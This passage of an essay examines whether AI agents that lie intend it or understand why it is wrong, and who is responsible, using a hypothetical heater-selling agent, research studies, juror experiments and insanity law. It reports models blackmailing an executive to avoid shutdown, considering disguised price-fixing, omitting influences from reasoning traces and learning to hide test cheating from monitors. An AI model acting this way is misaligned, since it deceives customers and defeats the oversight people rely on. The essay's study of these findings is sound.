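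*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when they needed more information. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models did better than non-experts on ready-made cases, but several did worse than humans when the relevant features were mixed in with other detail. That is a serious weakness in an agent, although newer models may have less of it.

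Newer results are more favourable. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models had done rather poorly when judged by how many of these points their answers covered. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair, because the philosophers had been asked to list the relevant points and the models hadn't, so they gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas.

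| Model | Share of philosophers' points in its ordinary answers | Share in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |

These figures are shares of the total score, which gives more weight to more important points. The models evidently knew more about what mattered than their ordinary answers showed. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did about as well as much stronger models. Even weak models may therefore learn from text how to list relevant considerations, and doing so is a poor measure of whether they can use them. Zhu and Lazar similarly say that the lists demonstrate knowledge, but that organising it into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

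How stable this knowledge is depends on what one measures. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that irrelevant changes to a scenario affected how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but had much less effect on the content of those features. But a study that Zhu and Lazar cite found that incidental emotional detail could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be true if models identify the same considerations each time but weigh them inconsistently. The sales agent would then always recognise that honesty matters, but could easily be persuaded to give it less weight.

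Experts still disagree about the moral abilities of current systems. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the roadmap, doesn't think they have moral competence, though UAB Reporter quotes him as saying that future ones might. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks frontier models probably reason about morality better than the median human. Lazar also distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that either can exist without the other.

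The test that might seem best, whether the reasons an agent gives predict what it does, is easier to interpret when the agent passes than when it fails. Suppose the sales agent explains that buyers rely on its answers. If it then answers honestly in many new situations, that's good evidence that it understands the reason and is guided by it. But if it lies, we can't tell whether it failed to understand or didn't care. The researcher would need to check separately whether it can still recognise its own lie as wrong, for instance by showing it the conversation with the names changed.

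### Calling an act unethical and doing it anyway

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and several other models did so in about 80%.

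The models often wrote out their reasoning before acting. Some described blackmail as unethical or risky, then decided that the threat justified it or that it was the most effective way to stop the shutdown. Instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. So the models could state the norm, and had sometimes just been reminded of it, but still broke it.

The study also provides some evidence of intent. In a control version where nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals didn't conflict with the company's, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, because the blackmail nearly disappeared when it no longer served a purpose. It was therefore not a random error or a general tendency to threaten people.

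It is less clear whether the models believed they were blackmailing anyone. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, although the model's comments may not show what it believed. The scenario also left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the percentages don't measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

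In the later vending simulations, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then considered a disguised version of it, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to older models or to threats of shutdown. Both cases are evidence that an agent can state a moral rule without being governed by it. They are weaker evidence of moral understanding, because writing "this is unethical" requires at most moral knowledge.

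### How much a reasoning trace can show

Much of this evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text that models write while working out what to do. If the sales agent wrote in its trace, "The wiring is faulty, but she won't buy it if I tell her," most people would take that as proof of intent. But a trace can be wrong about the agent's reasons, much as a person can sincerely misreport why they did something.

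*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often reasoning traces leave out something that influenced the answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and an accurate trace should mention this. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was information that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The rates may differ for newer models.

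A trace is therefore better evidence of what it contains than of what it omits. The sales agent could have lied to make the sale even if its trace never mentions it. The agent may also know that lying is wrong without writing this down, just as an experienced thief doesn't remind himself that theft is illegal.

Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about it in its reasoning trace. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer who trains a sales agent not to write about deceiving customers could therefore end up with an agent that still deceives them but leaves less evidence.

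Reasoning traces are probably more reliable when the agent needs them to do its task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. A scheme that involves several emails and a deadline is more likely to need written planning than a one-line lie about a heater.

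An investigator can also use a trace to decide what to test. In a harder version of the "banana" game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had, it started hinting at "banana". This change in behaviour confirmed what it had written. If the sales agent writes that the buyer will leave if she hears about the fault, the investigator can check whether the agent tells the truth to a buyer who has already paid.

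Remarks about wrongness are harder to check in this way. One could remove "this is dishonest" from the trace and let the agent continue. If it then acts differently, the remark was influencing its conduct. But if it acts the same, the agent may have written the remark without understanding it, or may have understood it and not cared.

### Is it only learned text?

Sceptics think that tests and traces of this kind can't reveal moral understanding in a language model, however good the results. They think the model has learned which words tend to follow which, so it writes that lying is wrong because people do, without grasping what a lie does to someone. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), introducing the *MoReBench* benchmark, write that these systems "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the facsimile problem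 similarly: a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath.

One objection is that the model has only learned surface patterns. If so, it should fail when a case looks familiar but differs in a way that matters, or when a case is unlike anything in its training, and tests can show whether it does. Tests can't answer a second objection, that no amount of success would be enough because a system that only processes text lacks something essential.

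Functionalists reply that understanding depends on what a system can do and how its states work together, not on what it is made of or how it learned. Brophy (2025) takes a practical version of this approach in *Black Box Deployed*. Because we can't easily see how language models work inside, Brophy proposes judging them as moral agents by ten functional criteria, including whether they respond appropriately to context. People also learn much of their moral vocabulary from others, so learning these words from text doesn't show that a model fails to understand them.

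A familiar sceptical argument is that a simulation isn't the real thing. A computer can simulate a hurricane perfectly without producing any wind or rain. Jelinek, in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, reports that the philosopher Gabriel once concluded on these grounds that machines only simulate thinking, but now holds that language models think without being conscious. Some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. A model aircraft is still an aircraft, and a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. The question is whether a computer that simulates understanding why a lie is wrong actually understands it, as with addition, or doesn't, as with the hurricane.

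If moral understanding is a set of abilities, as Hills holds, a machine with those abilities has it. If it also requires feelings, a machine without them only simulates it. A model trained on text may well miss things people rarely write down, but that doesn't show it can't grasp a reason people have explained thousands of times, such as why a buyer needs to be able to trust an answer about safety.

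The disagreement is less of an obstacle to judging intent. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test checks only whether the agent adapts when its lie no longer serves a purpose. A sceptic could accept, based on such a test, that the sales agent said something it had registered as false in order to make the sale, and still deny that it had any idea what was wrong with that.

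## Who is responsible when an AI agent meant it but did not understand?

Suppose reruns of the conversation show that the sales agent lied to close the sale, and other tests show that it has no grasp of why lying is wrong. The buyer wants someone held responsible for her burn. Blaming the agent seems as pointless as blaming a toddler, but the shop told it only to sell heaters, and nobody at the company that trained it intended the lie. This looks like a responsibility gap, where someone has been harmed but nobody can fairly be blamed.

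### The argument that nobody is accountable

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine describes in the manual how it will behave. Someone who uses the machine as the manual describes takes over control, and therefore responsibility. If the machine behaves differently from the manual's description, the maker is responsible.

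A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Better engineering couldn't have ruled out such errors either, since the lift learns by trial and error.

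The lift did not mean to strand anyone, so a closer parallel to the lying agent is the autonomous aircraft in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has a reason for this, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow stipulates that it acts intentionally and knows what it is doing, but not that it knows killing prisoners is wrong.

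Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers built a system to make its own choices, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. Holding the aircraft itself responsible makes sense, he thinks, only if we could punish it, and we could punish it only if it could suffer.

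Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot understand "the full moral dimensions of what they do". That comparison brings in moral understanding. Combined with Matthias's point about control, it yields the following argument about the heater:

1. The agent itself chose to lie to the buyer.
2. Only someone with moral understanding can be accountable for an act.
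3. The agent has no moral understanding.
4. A person is accountable for what the agent did only if they intended it or could have foreseen it.
5. Nobody intended the lie or could have foreseen it.
6. Nobody, therefore, is accountable for the lie.

The first step matters because if the agent were only a tool, the lie would be something the shop did with it.

### Was the lie the agent's own act?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms have intentions or act for reasons. A robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and has no desire to spare them the strain. A killer robot also can't become a pacifist, because it can't question the goal it has been given.

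Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and that none of these has to feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting it. Semler doesn't claim that current AI systems meet the conditions for moral agency, but the argument fits the behavioural tests of intent. If an agent stops lying once the sale is certain, it was lying to make the sale. The agent may be unable to question that goal, but it can still lie on purpose, just as a salesman can who has never questioned the point of selling.

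The first step therefore seems acceptable. But the shop may still have had something to do with the lie, just as it might if a human assistant had told the lie.

### Can the agent be accountable?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that machines can be moral agents without having minds. On their view, as Véliz reports it, an agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act, but to be responsible it also needs the right intentional states. By this standard, the sales agent is accountable for the lie even if it understands nothing, and the second step is false.

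But "accountable" here means little more than "the source of the harm", whereas the second step is about whether the agent can appropriately be blamed. Floridi and Sanders's sense is useful for deciding what to repair or switch off. The shop should take a lying agent offline before anyone has worked out who is to blame, but that doesn't give the buyer someone to answer for what happened to her. Véliz also worries that people who design and sell software will escape blame if we treat the software as a moral agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

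A stronger objection to the second step is Talbert's point that we can reasonably resent how someone treated us even if they lack moral competence. The objection works best for people like JoJo, whose cruelty expresses contempt for his victims. It is less clear that an agent with no feelings can hold anyone in contempt.

Véliz and Semler disagree most directly about the third step. Véliz thinks nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. On this view, a machine without feelings couldn't value anything, even if it could rank "values" by weight. Semler replies that an entity can have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without any conscious experience, as long as it can use information in memory and reasoning. These are still demanding conditions. Having moral concepts, for instance, plausibly includes being able to tell moral rules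 from mere conventions.

Neither position leads to a responsibility gap. If Semler is right and the agent meets the conditions, it can be morally responsible itself. If Véliz is right, the agent is a tool, and the people who made and manage it are responsible. A gap arises only if the agent is too independent for people to be responsible for its act but too limited to be responsible itself. Sparrow thinks machines could soon be in this position and would then probably remain in it.

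### What people could have foreseen

The fifth step is the weakest, because a developer can foresee that an agent told to make money will sometimes deceive people, even if nobody could have predicted this particular lie to this buyer. Andon Labs has published a case of an agent lying to a supplier in a simulated business. A company that puts a similar agent in charge of safety questions is taking a known risk.

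Matthias accepts something like this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as a different point, because it concerns the decision to sell the lift rather than the half hour on the 34th floor. He also denies that statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't tell us who is responsible when one fails.

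The distinction is sound, but Matthias may already concede all the buyer needs. She can blame the shop for letting an untested agent answer safety questions even if nobody there is to blame for the lie itself. Sparrow's own comparison supports her, since we condemn commanders who send children to fight even though the commanders don't control what each child does. Sparrow replies that an officer who took the blame for every wrongful killing by a machine would sometimes be punished for things he couldn't control. That is a good reason not to convict him of murder, but it doesn't excuse him for deploying a machine he had reason to distrust.

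Others would decide in advance who answers for a machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would place responsibility within the military chain of command. A shop could similarly name a manager to answer for its sales agent. The buyer would then know who owes her an apology and a refund, though the manager wouldn't be the one who lied.

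Matthias has since put more weight on the companies. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. On that view, the power of those who could answer for the harm is as much of a problem as the unpredictability of their machines.

### A gap in punishment

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) separates paying for a harm from being punished for it. The law can close a gap in compensation fairly easily, by making a company pay even if it wasn't at fault or by setting up an insurance fund. What Danaher calls the retribution gap, where people want to punish a culprit but nobody deserves punishment, is harder to close.

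Danaher cites experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and others in which they fit the punishment to how blameworthy someone is. Robots will do more and more harm, but they probably lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers will rarely deserve much either, because in Danaher's view retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Large teams build these machines, so any blame is also spread thinly over many people.

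Someone who believes in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that people whose desire for punishment has no proper target might, for example, find a scapegoat. They might also take it out on the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in a British sitcom when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. A company could benefit from making robots that attract blame, and Joo's experiment with the guitar-playing "Tony" gives weak evidence that this could work.

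Danaher's version is more plausible than the claim that nobody is accountable at all. In the heater case, the injury may be severe while the shop was only careless. That also happens in ordinary accidents, and people learn to accept it. It is harder to accept here because something set out to deceive the buyer.

### The four heater cases

The four versions of the heater case raise different questions about the people involved. Suppose a developer trained the model, the shop deployed it, and an employee, its user, told it to clear the old stock. None of them told it to lie. The table gives examples of what would make each of them blameworthy.

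| | Developer | Shop (deployer) | Employee (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake without moral grasp | Trained the agent to answer safety questions without checking | Gave the agent an inspection report it should have known was wrong | Noticed the scorched plug and didn't record it |
| Mistake with moral grasp | The same | The same | The same |
| Lie without moral grasp | Released an agent that could deceive people without testing whether it would | Judged the agent only by its sales and never read its messages | Saw it lie to an earlier customer and said nothing |
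| Lie with moral grasp | Tested what the agent says about lying, but not whether it lies | Took its fine words about honesty as proof that it was honest | The same as for a lie without moral grasp |

If the agent was mistaken about the fault, its moral understanding makes little difference to who is to blame. An investigator needs to find out where the false belief came from. But an agent without moral understanding was honest only by luck, since it would have hidden the fault if it had known. If the developer and the shop learn this, they have a reason to act before the next sale. An investigator who stopped at the faulty report would not discover that the agent was willing to hide faults.

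The gap argument was made for the case where an agent lies intentionally without understanding why lying is wrong. The agent's intent doesn't excuse the people who assigned its work, because they gave a job that requires honesty to something that couldn't understand why honesty matters. A shop that left a six-year-old in charge of the counter couldn't excuse itself by saying that the child had decided what to tell the customers.

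How the blame divides depends on what each party knew. If the developer had assured the shop that the agent wouldn't deceive customers, the developer bears more of the blame. If both had tested the agent thoroughly and it lied in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias points out that societies already accept some accidents of this kind and share the costs through taxes and insurance.

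### An agent that knew better

If the agent instead understood why lying to the buyer was wrong and lied anyway, the third step of the gap argument is false. The argument then no longer gives us a reason to excuse the agent.

Another possible excuse is that the agent recognised the wrong but lacked moral motivation, perhaps because its training left it indifferent to anything except sales. This hardly counts as an excuse in people. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton's participants, for example, blamed the psychopathic attacker almost as much as the football fan. Sparrow could still object that punishing the agent would be empty unless it can suffer, although *The Gradient's Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that there are reasons to punish robots. Véliz would say the case is impossible because an agent without feelings never really recognised the wrong, though on Semler's account it could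 have.

We could at least ask such an agent why it lied and criticise its answer. Whether it would also be accountable depends on whether blame needs a target that can suffer or care.

Even if the agent were fully to blame, that wouldn't reduce anyone else's blame. When a human assistant knowingly lies and his manager has ignored earlier complaints about him, both are at fault. The developer may be even more to blame here than when an agent lies without understanding that lying is wrong. Lynch and colleagues found that models sometimes called blackmail unethical and then went ahead with it, so developers have had fair warning that a model can give the right moral answers and still act wrongly. Teaching the agent more about why lying is wrong would be the wrong remedy, since it already knows.

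### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

People often treat blame as something to divide up. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, report three studies with 628 participants about harms that a person and a machine had each independently contributed to. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and in the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. So if people put some of the blame on an AI but a court can't, it matters who gets that share.

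Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans who acted as jurors, each working alone. Every participant judged two of four stories in which someone came to harm unintentionally:

- a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping;
- a diet plan from an AI that harmed a man with kidney problems;
- an author's unpublished manuscript that leaked through an AI system after an editor had used it;
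- business files that an AI system deleted without asking.

Participants first learned three simplified legal tests of fault: whether someone had taken less than reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without them, and whether they could have foreseen it.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants gave it some fault in 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript and 37% about the deleted files, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet plan. One participant gave the AI 65% for deleting files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it less because "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

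Participants who saw more of a mind in AI did not blame the AI in the stories significantly more. Blame correlated weakly with perceived agency (0.12) and perceived experience (0.11). This is only a rough test, because participants rated the AI systems they use in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

In the second phase, participants learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three parties. Three participants who had given identical answers about the manuscript, where the author is the victim and the editor is the user, now disagreed.

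| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it among the victim, the deployer and the user in proportion to their existing shares. Those three parties had 85% of the fault in total, so dividing each share by 0.85 brings the total to 100%, with 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user.

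The third juror took 15 points from the AI and 10 from the deployer, then added 15 to the victim and 10 to the user. Together, the victim and the user got about 17 points more than the proportional answer would have given them. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, this juror's change of mind would have cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. They measured it in the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault. By the first juror's approach, in which the deployer takes the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the victim in 23, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the second juror's proportional approach, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding the two judgments that had given the AI all of the fault.

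The 73% figure counts the second juror as shifting blame away from the deployer, although that juror only reassigned the AI's share of the blame once the AI was ruled out. The figure shows a problem only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer usually does for an employee. The 27% is better evidence that some people shift blame away from the deployer. Even that figure may be too high, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and no comparison group answered again without being told that the AI couldn't be at fault.

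The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to change who pays. Some participants learned only rules under which payments rise and fall smoothly with fault. The rest each learned one rule with a sudden cut-off. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant who is partly at fault. Two other rules had similar cut-offs at around 50% fault. An on-screen calculator showed the payments that would result from each division of fault.

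Few jurors took advantage of this. Jurors' findings crossed a cut-off in 10 of the 258 judgments under such a rule (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 in the other group (2.3%). One juror raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything, and explained the change with an assumption about what the deployer had promised. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%. None of the jurors who explained such a change mentioned the rule.

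Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the law could safely apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company when the user has no money. They admit this wouldn't help when jurors move the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone.

All four stories described unintentional harm, and none specified whether the AI had meant to do anything or understood that it was wrong. An AI agent that lied on purpose would probably attract more blame initially, as the bank-robbing AI did in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, so jurors would have more blame to shift elsewhere.

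### A tool that shares responsibility

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people divide responsibility between the human user and the AI system, which they shouldn't do if they see the system simply as a tool. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of danger by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

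When the car crashed, an active assistant was rated 47 points higher than an inactive one, and the driver was rated 28 points lower. When the car avoided the crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points and the driver's fell by 43. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet participants clearly agreed that the assistant was a tool. In a second study, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI, and whether that system was active had no significant effect on either rating.

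Part of this apparent paradox may come from the word "responsible". We can say that good brakes were responsible for preventing a crash without crediting them with a mind. That use of the word would explain why participants held the assistant so much more responsible for a success than for a failure. After a crash, they still rated even an active assistant 68 points below the driver. But the word's ambiguity doesn't explain why the AI label mattered or why the driver's share fell. Véliz can call an algorithm a tool and conclude that people are responsible for it, but many people accept the first claim without fully accepting the second.

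### Judging the people who designed it

People may also judge a machine differently when someone reminds them who built it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless diverted onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four versions of the choice.

| Whose choice participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
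|---|---|---|
| A repairman's | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot's | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot's, after company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers', in programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman. When the story mentioned the engineers, participants were less willing to accept sacrificing one miner to save four, whether they were judging the robot or the engineers. Acceptance fell from 71.1% to 61.8% in one case, which was statistically significant, and to 62.9% in the other, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter rules once they can see the human choices behind the machine. Engineers can think about the decision for months, rather than the seconds a repairman has.

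The result suggests that people may judge the lie about the heater more strictly if a report names those who trained, tested and deployed the agent. But participants were asked what is permissible, not who deserves blame. The engineers in the story had also programmed the choice that participants judged, while the developer of the sales agent never chose the lie.

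## Does the law ask about intent and moral understanding separately?

If the sales agent were a person on trial for fraud, the prosecutor would have to prove that it meant to deceive the buyer, but not that it knew deceiving her was wrong. Criminal courts consider intent, or something close to it, for almost every serious offence. They consider moral knowledge mainly when the defendant is mentally ill or very young. Civil courts can often award compensation without considering either. An AI agent can't be a defendant, so the state of mind that matters in court is usually that of somebody at the shop or the developer.

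### What a crime requires

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness (ignoring a risk one is aware of) and negligence (missing a risk one should have noticed).

Courts can't observe any of these directly. As Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent*, they infer them from what the defendant did and the circumstances. Someone who keeps trying new ways around an obstacle, for instance, probably has a purpose. (Jurors may find some of these inferences hard, since lay people struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness.)

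All four concern what the defendant wanted, or knew or should have known about the facts. None requires the defendant to know that the act was wrong, and a defendant who sincerely believes that a crime was morally right normally has no defence. The trader who never saw anything wrong with lying to customers can therefore be guilty of fraud. The law is closer here to Harman, who thinks that knowing what one is doing is enough for blame, than to Rosen. Lawmakers, unlike philosophers, also have a practical reason to reject a defence of sincere moral ignorance, because almost any defendant could claim it and fanatics would have the strongest claim.

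### The M'Naghten rule

The main exception is insanity. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the government was persecuting him, shot and killed the British prime minister's private secretary. The jury acquitted him, and after a public outcry the judges set out a test that much of the English-speaking world adopted. A defendant has a defence if a disease of the mind left him in either of two positions:

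- *Factual limb:* he did not know "the nature and quality of the act he was doing".
- *Moral limb:* he knew what he was doing, but did not know that it was wrong.

The rule thus separates factual knowledge from moral knowledge, but it doesn't require moral understanding. The Model Penal Code's insanity test comes closer to requiring it, because the court considers whether the defendant could "appreciate" the wrongfulness of the act, which seems to take more than having learned a rule.

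### Two defendants and a dog

In 1995 Kansas gave up the M'Naghten rule. Under its new statute, mental illness is a defence only if it kept the defendant from having the mental state that the crime requires. Defendants can still deny mens rea by arguing that mental illness kept them from knowing what they were doing, but it is no longer a defence that it kept them from knowing the act was morally wrong.

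The case that tested the statute arose from four killings during a divorce. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports*, Karen Kahler left her husband James in early 2009 and took their three children with her. On Thanksgiving weekend he drove to her grandmother's house and shot and killed Karen, the grandmother and his two teenage daughters, but let his nine-year-old son escape. Before the trial, Kahler argued that Kansas had unconstitutionally abolished the insanity defence. The judge disagreed, which left him to argue that severe depression had prevented him from forming an intent to kill. The jury convicted him and imposed the death penalty.

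Kahler took his case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him in 2020 by six votes to three. It held that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not require states to acquit a mentally ill defendant who could not tell that his crime was wrong.

In his dissent in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), Justice Breyer explains what was at stake using two imaginary defendants who each shot and killed a person because of severe mental illness. One thought the victim was a dog, and the other thought a dog had ordered him to kill the victim. The table shows how they fare under different rules.

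| Insanity rule | Thought the victim was a dog | Thought a dog ordered the killing |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten, both limbs | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Factual limb only, as in Kansas | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Moral limb only | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Moral limb only, with "wrong" meaning "illegal" | Not guilty | Guilty if he knew that the killing was illegal |

In her majority opinion in *Kahler v. Kansas*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a state's rule about criminal responsibility violates due process only if it offends a principle so deeply rooted in legal tradition that it counts as fundamental. She found too little agreement about insanity in that tradition to establish such a principle. Some early English writers excused a madman because he could not tell good from evil, but more famous ones, such as Henry de Bracton in the 13th century and Edward Coke in the 17th, wrote of people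 so lacking in reason that they could not form a criminal intent. As Kagan read the history, no court treated moral incapacity as a defence in its own right until M'Naghten's case.

Even after 1843, American states adopted different rules. Some added a defence for people who could not control what they did. In sixteen, the test became whether the defendant knew that the act was illegal, not whether he knew it was immoral. Kagan quotes a Victorian judge's example of a man who knows that killing is a crime but kills someone under the delusion that the death will save the human race. He is guilty if "wrong" means illegal, but not if it means immoral. If the constitution required the moral test, the laws of those 16 states would be invalid, as would those of Kansas and the four states with similar rules.

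The majority also pointed out that Kansas allows defendants to raise moral incapacity at sentencing. A convicted defendant can present evidence that he didn't understand that his act was wrong, didn't realise it was criminal or couldn't control himself. The judge can reduce his sentence or send him to a mental health facility instead of prison. He may therefore end up in much the same institution as someone acquitted and then committed in another state. The judge can also adjust the sentence to the degree of blame, which an all-or-nothing verdict doesn't allow.

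Kagan reasoned that Kansas's choice depends on disputed questions of psychiatry and morality, which the Constitution leaves to the states. The majority didn't say that Kansas had chosen well, and she allowed that some of the justices who voted with her might consider the state's view benighted.

Breyer read the history differently. He noted that a lion stalks and kills its prey intentionally but commits no crime, so when Bracton compared madmen to animals, he can't have meant only that they lack intentions. In 1724 an English court tried a man named Arnold, who had shot Lord Onslow in the belief that Onslow had bewitched him. The judge told the jury that the shooting was plainly wilful, and that what remained was whether Arnold could distinguish good from evil. If intent had been enough, there would have been nothing left to ask. (Kagan relied on the same case, because the judge also spoke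 of a man who knows no more of what he is doing than an infant or a wild beast.)

Breyer saw no moral difference between his two defendants. He also argued that Kansas had kept the less useful part of the defence, because mental illness seldom makes people mistake a human being for a dog or a tree. It more often gives them deluded reasons for doing what they fully intend to do. He did not think sentencing made up for the loss, since the judge decides whether to be lenient and the defendant still has a murder conviction.

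The historical record looks mixed, which favours the majority, whose test requires a clear tradition. Breyer's argument is stronger as a claim about what the law should be. But his second defendant is wrong about a fact as well as about morality, since no dog gave him an order, and his false belief explains why he thought he should kill. JoJo, the dictator's son, has no delusions. He tortures people because his father taught him to, and without a disease of the mind he would have no defence under the M'Naghten rule either. The law therefore offers much less support than one might expect for the idea that moral ignorance alone excuses wrongdoing.

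Arizona did the reverse of Kansas and kept only the moral limb, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2006. Breyer points out that the two changes aren't equivalent, because someone who doesn't know that he is killing a person can't know that he is doing wrong. The moral limb alone therefore protects both defendants in Breyer's example.

This also shows that the moral limb concerns knowledge about a particular act, not moral understanding in general. The man who took his victim for a dog may understand why murder is wrong. Similarly, a sales agent that believes the heater is safe doesn't know that its reply is wrong, even if it understands why lying is wrong. An investigator who asked only "Did it know that this was wrong?" would get the same answer for that agent as for one that lied without understanding why lying is wrong. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to ask whether the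 agent knew about the fault and, separately, whether it understands why deceiving buyers is wrong.

### Children and companies

The old common law treated moral understanding as a separate question from intent when the defendant was a child. Breyer cites the 17th-century jurist Matthew Hale, who held that children under 14 were subject to the criminal law only if they "had discretion to judge between good and evil". Under this rule, a ten-year-old who took a loaf on purpose was guilty only if he also had that discretion.

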